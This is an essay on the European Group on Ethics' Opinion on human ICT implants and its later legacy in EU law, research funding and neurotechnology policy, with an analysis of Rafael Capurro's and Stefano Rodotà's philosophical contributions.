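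Annex XVI of the 2017 Regulation extends the rules for medical devices to some products without a medical purpose. It covers items that surgeons place in the body to modify its anatomy. A chip that opens a door does not do this, so it appears to fall outside the list. The annex also covers equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or fields that "penetrate the cranium". That wording fits a device worn on the head better than an electrode implanted in a healthy brain, though the Group was more worried about the electrode.

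The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the 1995 directive that the Group relied on, though not the 2002 directive on electronic communications. It requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing in advance, much as the Group wanted every implant's effect on privacy to be checked. Like the 1995 directive, it lets member states decide that consent alone is not enough to allow the use of sensitive data.

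The GDPR regulates what organisations do with data and has no rule on whether anyone may inject a chip. It does not apply to someone who uses a chip purely at home, for example to unlock their own front door. Its principle of data minimisation has the ordinary meaning, not the bodily one the Group gave the term. The shared name is not evidence that the Opinion influenced the GDPR, because German law had such a principle before 2005 and the Group cited it.

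In *The Use of Chip Implants for Workers*, a 2018 study for the European Parliament, Graveling, Winski and Dixon confirm that the main legal obstacles to compulsory chips at work come from data protection and human rights law. They conclude that a legislature would need an overriding reason, perhaps national security, to set those rights aside, and would almost certainly have to show that no effective alternative existed. This is close to the Group's surveillance rule, most likely because both draw on the European Convention on Human Rights, from which the Group took its test of necessity.

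### Research money, and the rules attached to it

The Group wanted the EU's Seventh Framework Programme, which funded research from 2007 to 2013, to support work on the long-term social, cultural and health effects of implants. Some work on ethics followed. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes ETICA, a project that identified emerging information technologies and the ethical issues they raise. According to Lancaster University, another project, ICTethics, included research on assistive robotics and "smart" implants. Neither was a long-term study of people who have implants. In 2018, Graveling and colleagues still found no systematic studies of the health effects of RFID chips on human wearers. They considered the cancers reported in mice unlikely to occur in people, but could not rule them out.

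The Opinion had a more direct effect on the conditions for funding. The European Commission annexed ethical guidelines for ICT research to its *Guide for Applicants* for a 2010 call and kept them in a guide of September 2011. These guidelines repeat the Group's enhancement rule almost word for word, including the "normal" range and access according to need. They also include its prohibitions on using implants to change identity, dominate others or control their will remotely.

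The guidelines apply the enhancement rule to what researchers may develop, whereas the Group had written about who should have access to implants. They were not law, and a company spending its own money could ignore them. Still, their wording is too close to the Opinion's to be a coincidence, which makes them the strongest evidence that the Opinion influenced official policy.

### The review that did not come

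The Group wrote that it would "have to return to this subject" and that a review might be necessary in three to five years, between March 2008 and March 2010. In that period it adopted Opinions on agricultural technologies and on synthetic biology, but none on implants.

Two later Opinions came closer to the subject, but neither was the review. Opinion No. 26, of February 2012, dealt with information and communication technologies in general, as did the public round table that prepared it, which is recorded in the European Commission's *Ethical aspects of information and communication technologies* (2012). The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Ethics of Security and Surveillance Technologies* (2014), Opinion No. 28, answered a request from Commission President Barroso. Two of its rapporteurs, Inez de Beaufort and Linda Nielsen, had signed the implant Opinion nine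 years earlier, so the Group retained some experience of the subject.

The Commission's own research centre, the JRC, seems to have forgotten the earlier text. Its *Governance of ICT Security* (2013) wrongly describes Opinion No. 26 as the first in which the Group extended its analysis to ICT. This mistake would be surprising if people in Brussels had regarded No. 26 as an update of the advice on implants.

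### Chips and brain interfaces since then

Consumer chips have not spread as the Group feared. Graveling and colleagues collected estimates in 2018 that put the number of people with RFID implants at 2,000 to 10,000 worldwide, and they suspected that their sources had an interest in high figures. Andreas Sjöström, a technology executive, boarded a flight from Stockholm to Paris in January 2016 using a chip in his hand instead of a boarding pass. He told Michael in *Interview with Andreas Sjöström* that such chips were a "dead end". He found them impractical and thought there were easier ways to prove one's identity. This is one user's opinion, but it agrees with the Group's view that a less invasive tool can usually do the job. Inconvenience may have limited consumer chips more than any law did.

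Brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device with signals from the brain, have advanced much further. Warwick cites trials in which paralysed people moved a cursor, operated a robot arm and, by 2016, regained some control of their own arm. The American company Neuralink first implanted its device in a person, who was also paralysed, in January 2024. These uses fit the Group's conditions for medical implants fairly well, but it is harder to judge cases in which healthy people want the same device.

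International bodies have taken up that question under the name of neurotechnology. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed ethical principles for brain-computer interfaces in 2020 and noted that Chile was considering a constitutional amendment, which Chile adopted the following year. At UNESCO, the International Bioethics Committee asked whether people need new human rights to protect their mental privacy and integrity, which the Group had tried to protect through existing rights.

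In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is firmer than the Opinion about children, advising against non-therapeutic use while their brains are still developing, and it asks for explicit consent and transparency where employers use the technology. Like the Opinion, it is not binding, but it has the backing of governments, not only of twelve advisers. It does not settle how far healthy adults may enhance themselves, and it does not cover an identification chip such as VeriChip, which has no connection to the nervous system.

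## What was Capurro's own view of implants, and how much of it is in the Opinion?

Capurro stated his own view most directly seven years after the Opinion, in his foreword to *Human ICT Implants*, the 2012 book that Gasson and colleagues edited. He did not reject implants there. He objected to a common way of thinking about them, in which technology is neutral and people only have to tell good uses from bad ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

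1. A technology changes the options people have, so it is not neutral, whatever anyone then does with it.
2. Thinking about a technology therefore includes thinking about how it changes us.
3. Medicine and engineering can describe a body as an information-processing device that someone can repair or enhance. That describes *what* a person is, but my body also concerns *who* I am.
4. I am not an isolated subject. Who I am depends on my dealings with family, friends, colleagues and others.
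5. An implant is therefore in *my* body as well as in "the human body", and it affects a particular life that I share with other people.

The first step is true but uninformative, since even a pencil changes people's options. The argument depends mainly on the third. Suppose a brain stimulator stops a patient's tremor but makes the patient impulsive, and the family feels it is living with a stranger. A list of risks and benefits would count the end of the tremor as a benefit and the impulsiveness as a side effect. Capurro would also ask who the patient has become to the family and to other people.

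Such a list also depends on the person who weighs the risks beforehand judging the result by the same standards afterwards. Someone whose character changes may be content with an outcome they would once have refused. Capurro's argument does not settle which judgement should count, but a list of risks and benefits can easily leave the question out.

### The body as data

The philosophy behind the foreword is older than the foreword itself. Capurro worked out some of it in 2001, in e-mails with the Australian philosopher Michael Eldred. He presented it at Oxford in December 2005, nine months after the Opinion, in a keynote published as *Towards an Ontological Foundation of Information Ethics* (Capurro, 2006).

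Capurro calls the outlook he describes "digital ontology". He thinks people today believe they understand a thing to the extent that they can digitise it. He adapts George Berkeley's claim that, for the objects of knowledge, to be is to be perceived, into "to be is to be digital". He calls this a conjecture about the spirit of the age, and does not mean that things consist of ones and zeros or that everyone consciously thinks this way. His evidence is thin. He mainly cites a handbook on the philosophy of computing and Manuel Castells's books on the information age, which show only that scholars were interested in digital technology.

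Capurro takes the next step in his argument from Martin Heidegger's example of a hammer. A carpenter finds the hammer too heavy for the job. A physicist describes the same hammer as a mass at a certain point in space, which leaves out the carpenter's complaint. The physicist's description is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the hammer was never more than a mass.

Capurro accepts digital description as one way of seeing things, which he calls "digital ontology". When people take it for the whole truth, he calls it "digital metaphysics". The labels are awkward because many philosophers count ontology as a part of metaphysics, but the distinction is clear enough. A cardiologist who reads the data from a pacemaker is using a digital description, but would be adopting a digital metaphysics if they thought the patient was nothing more than such data.

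He believes this second attitude gives up a basis for ethics. In the keynote, he describes the body as what people first of all take care of, in themselves and each other. Through it they share a world, have a past and a future, and are born and die. Capurro understands human dignity as the respect owed to this bodily existence. A recording of a heartbeat has no future and cannot dread an operation. People protect the recording because of the person it comes from, so he bases data protection on the human lives behind the data, "not on the dignity of the digital".

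This shows that a digital description leaves out the reasons for caring about a patient, but not that people who rely on such descriptions stop caring. A scientist may believe that human beings are entirely physical systems and still think that their suffering matters. Capurro needs further argument or evidence that the theory changes how people behave.

### Floridi's alternative

In part of the keynote, Capurro disputes the views of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had proposed a much wider ethics of information. Floridi regards things as information entities, calls their whole environment the "infosphere", and equates evil with damage to it. He holds that anything that exists deserves some degree of respect simply because it exists. A customer profile deserves a little, which other considerations can override, while human dignity deserves absolute respect.

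An advantage of Floridi's view is that it offers an explanation of why it is wrong to destroy something that nobody will miss, which an ethics that starts from people has trouble explaining. He also does not value a customer profile as highly as a person.

Capurro replies that existing and having moral worth are different things. He sees in Floridi's thesis the old metaphysical doctrine that being and goodness coincide, and he points out that nobody feels obliged to respect spam. Floridi can reply that the respect due to spam is very slight and easily overridden, so the example is weaker than it looks. Capurro's better objection is that Floridi asks what is good for the infosphere before asking whom the infosphere is good for.

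Capurro and Floridi would probably agree about most implants. Both have reason to forbid a stranger to alter the data in a patient's pacemaker. They would differ over data that no longer concern anyone, such as an untraceable log from a discarded implant, because only Floridi would have to grant such data some small claim to respect. Capurro's warning about reducing the body to data applies to someone who thinks a patient is nothing but data, and the passages he quotes do not show that Floridi thought so.

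### Which rapporteur wrote which passage?

The Opinion does not name the drafter of any passage, so readers can only infer authorship from what the two rapporteurs wrote elsewhere.

Section 5.5 of the Opinion, on general ethical questions, is closest to Capurro's own view. In it, the European Group on Ethics described an outlook in which people are parts of a system of "natural and artificial messages" and the body "can be seen as data". The Group objected that this outlook oversimplifies the relations between the body, language and imagination, and added that dignity concerns "the human self as an embodied self". Capurro quoted the passage on data at Oxford, credited it to the Group and built on it.

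The quotation alone proves only that he agreed with the passage, because the keynote came later. But his ideas on digital ontology went back to 2001, and he published on the theory of messages in 2003, so probably either he drafted the passage or someone else drafted it with his work in mind.

Section 6.1, which opens the recommendations, is much closer to Rodotà's 2005 Italian essay *Persona, libertà, tecnologia*. Both texts quote a promise from Magna Carta, "We shall not lay hand upon thee", and connect it with habeas corpus, the protection against unlawful detention. Rodotà describes an "electronic body", the personal information about someone held in countless databases. He thinks every citizen now has two bodies, as medieval lawyers said the king did. The Opinion likewise calls for respect for a body that is "both physical and electronic", and for data protection to provide a "habeas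 data".

Rodotà's essay also has an example more memorable than any in the Opinion. A Californian primary school made its pupils wear radio tags around their necks to track their movements. One girl told her parents that she did not want to become a packet of cereal.

The ethical chapter should not simply be credited to Capurro, the philosopher, and the legal one to Rodotà, the jurist. The ethical chapter's opening passage on "networked individuals" has a close parallel in Rodotà's essay, which uses the English phrase "networked persons". He used the phrase again in a later paper for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (in *New Technologies and Human Rights*). The essay and the Opinion both date from 2005, so he may have brought the wording to the Group or taken it from the Group.

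The two rapporteurs' ideas also mixed. In *Wandel der Medizin in digitalen Informationsgesellschaften*, a German article on digital medicine, Capurro (2010) wrote that legal protection of the body's data turns habeas corpus into "habeas data". Rodotà rejected the slogan "we are our data" as reductionist. An idea that looks typical of one may therefore have come from the other, or from their conversations.

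The definition of dignity that the Opinion quotes is unlikely to reflect Capurro's own view. It makes dignity "intrinsic to human substance", but at Oxford he wanted an account of dignity without that kind of metaphysics. He may have accepted the definition as a compromise, or as one of several attempts to define dignity, which is how the Opinion introduces it.

The Opinion also omits his distinction between "who" and "what" and his claim that no technology is neutral. The Group described the inviolability of the body as a barrier against "possible misuse", which is close to the division between good and bad uses that Capurro criticised in 2012. His philosophy made little difference to the recommendations. His influence is easier to see in some of the Group's open questions, such as how far implants transform our social and cultural environment.

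### How Capurro looked back

In January 2006 Capurro presented the Opinion in Berlin at a forum on brain implants held by Germany's National Ethics Council, according to *Forschung und Praxis*, his own list of his research and public work. The forum's title was a question about whether such implants were a stimulus or a means of control.

Capurro's 2010 article in German is sharper than the Opinion. He warned that implants which regulate bodily processes can seriously affect a patient's personality. He distinguished the body as a physical object (*Körper*) from the body as a person lives it (*Leib*). He asked doctors to warn patients against illusions about perfecting the body, and attacked the "hype" of transhumanism, which favours enhancing humans with technology. He also wrote of a biotech and infotech "terrorism of happiness", a striking phrase, but not one that helps a doctor advise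 a patient who wants a particular device.

In his foreword, Capurro quotes a more measured ethical evaluation that he wrote with Michael Nagenborg in 2011 for the EU project ETICA. They found neuro-electronics more worrying than implants used in "ambient intelligence" (surroundings with built-in computers that respond to people), because neuro-electronics links a computer directly to the brain and nervous system. They were most concerned about the use of "pre-conscious" brain processes, which they considered in conflict with human dignity. But they granted that medical uses might contribute to people's welfare and so "foster human dignity".

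The point about pre-conscious signals is more specific than the Opinion's general caution about brain implants. It also raises a problem for consent, because people cannot decide from moment to moment whether to release a signal they are not aware of. But a device for a paralysed person might need to use such signals. Dignity would then be a reason both for and against the same implant, and the passage Capurro quotes does not explain how to weigh these reasons.

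In 2012 Capurro thought the questions of 2005 were as relevant as ever. In the foreword he repeated seven of them, on autonomy, reversibility, privacy, enhancement, online connection, visibility and tracking, but left out those on racism, military misuse, and whether someone with enough implants would cease to be a human being. He considered the Group's rule on surveillance "even more crucial" than in 2005 because of new technological developments. He did not say which ones, though he had earlier listed cloud computing, robotics and ambient intelligence among the advances since the Opinion.

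*Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents* (Capurro 2012), which began as a talk in Brussels in 2009 and appeared in Spanish in 2010, mentions implants only briefly. Capurro considered the shift to seeing the body as digital data more fundamental than any device inside it. He gave the paper again in Vienna in 2015. He does not seem to have published a separate judgement on the brain implants that companies have tested in people since then, so we can only guess his opinion of them.

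### Does "who, not what" lead to a rule?

Despite their difficulties, dignity and consent gave the Group some definite rules, such as the ban on controlling another person's will, but no prohibition follows from Capurro's argument about "who" alone. He came close to admitting this in a discussion of whether anyone can own or patent living things, where he wrote that a theory based on embodiment is "more difficult to translate into clear delimitations". He considered it a weaker foundation than those of Aristotle and Kant, but perhaps a more plausible one today.

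The argument may still support a wider duty to inform patients. The Group wanted them to hear about benefits, health risks, and the danger that others might locate them or read their data. If an implant can affect who someone is, the doctor should also discuss possible changes in character and relationships. The argument also explains why the same device can raise different questions for different people. A cochlear implant may help an adult who has lost their hearing return to their old life, whereas a deaf child has no earlier life with hearing to return to.

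Another possible rule comes from the Oxford keynote, where Capurro adopts Heidegger's distinction between caring for people by taking over their concerns, which can dominate them, and caring for them by helping them deal with those concerns themselves. He did not apply this to implants, but it would favour devices that patients can adjust themselves, and it gives a reason to be wary of even well-meant outside control. Rodotà mentions a more practical version, a "right to make silent the chip", which would let people cut the connection themselves.

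The same argument can also help someone who wants an implant. If my body concerns who I am, I have a strong claim to decide what goes into it. For someone like Kevin Warwick, who felt that his implant was part of himself, a ban could interfere with what Capurro wants to protect. Capurro might reply that a self exists among other people, whose lives the implant also affects. But those people may welcome it. Capurro hoped that the debate would become above all a matter of "personal thinking and decision-making in everyday life". He also wrote that going beyond our nature through technology can be a source of self-esteem.

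Rodotà later moved further in this direction, far from the enhancement rule in the Opinion he had signed. In his later paper he cites the Paralympic athlete Aimée Mullins, who called changing one's body through technology "not an advantage, but a right". He raises the question of a right to enhancement and suggests that a democracy could accept even "post-human" changes if the technology were safe and equally accessible, and everyone remained free to govern their own body.

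Capurro's philosophy also makes it harder to say why implants deserve rules of their own. At Oxford he followed the Swiss psychiatrist Medard Boss, who held that a person's bodily existence extends as far as their openness to the world, and so beyond the skin. On that view, a mobile phone might be as much a part of who I am as a chip in my arm. Rodotà wondered in his 2005 essay whether the phone had become an extension of our bodies or we had become appendages of the phone. The chip still differs from the phone because its wearer cannot leave it at home.
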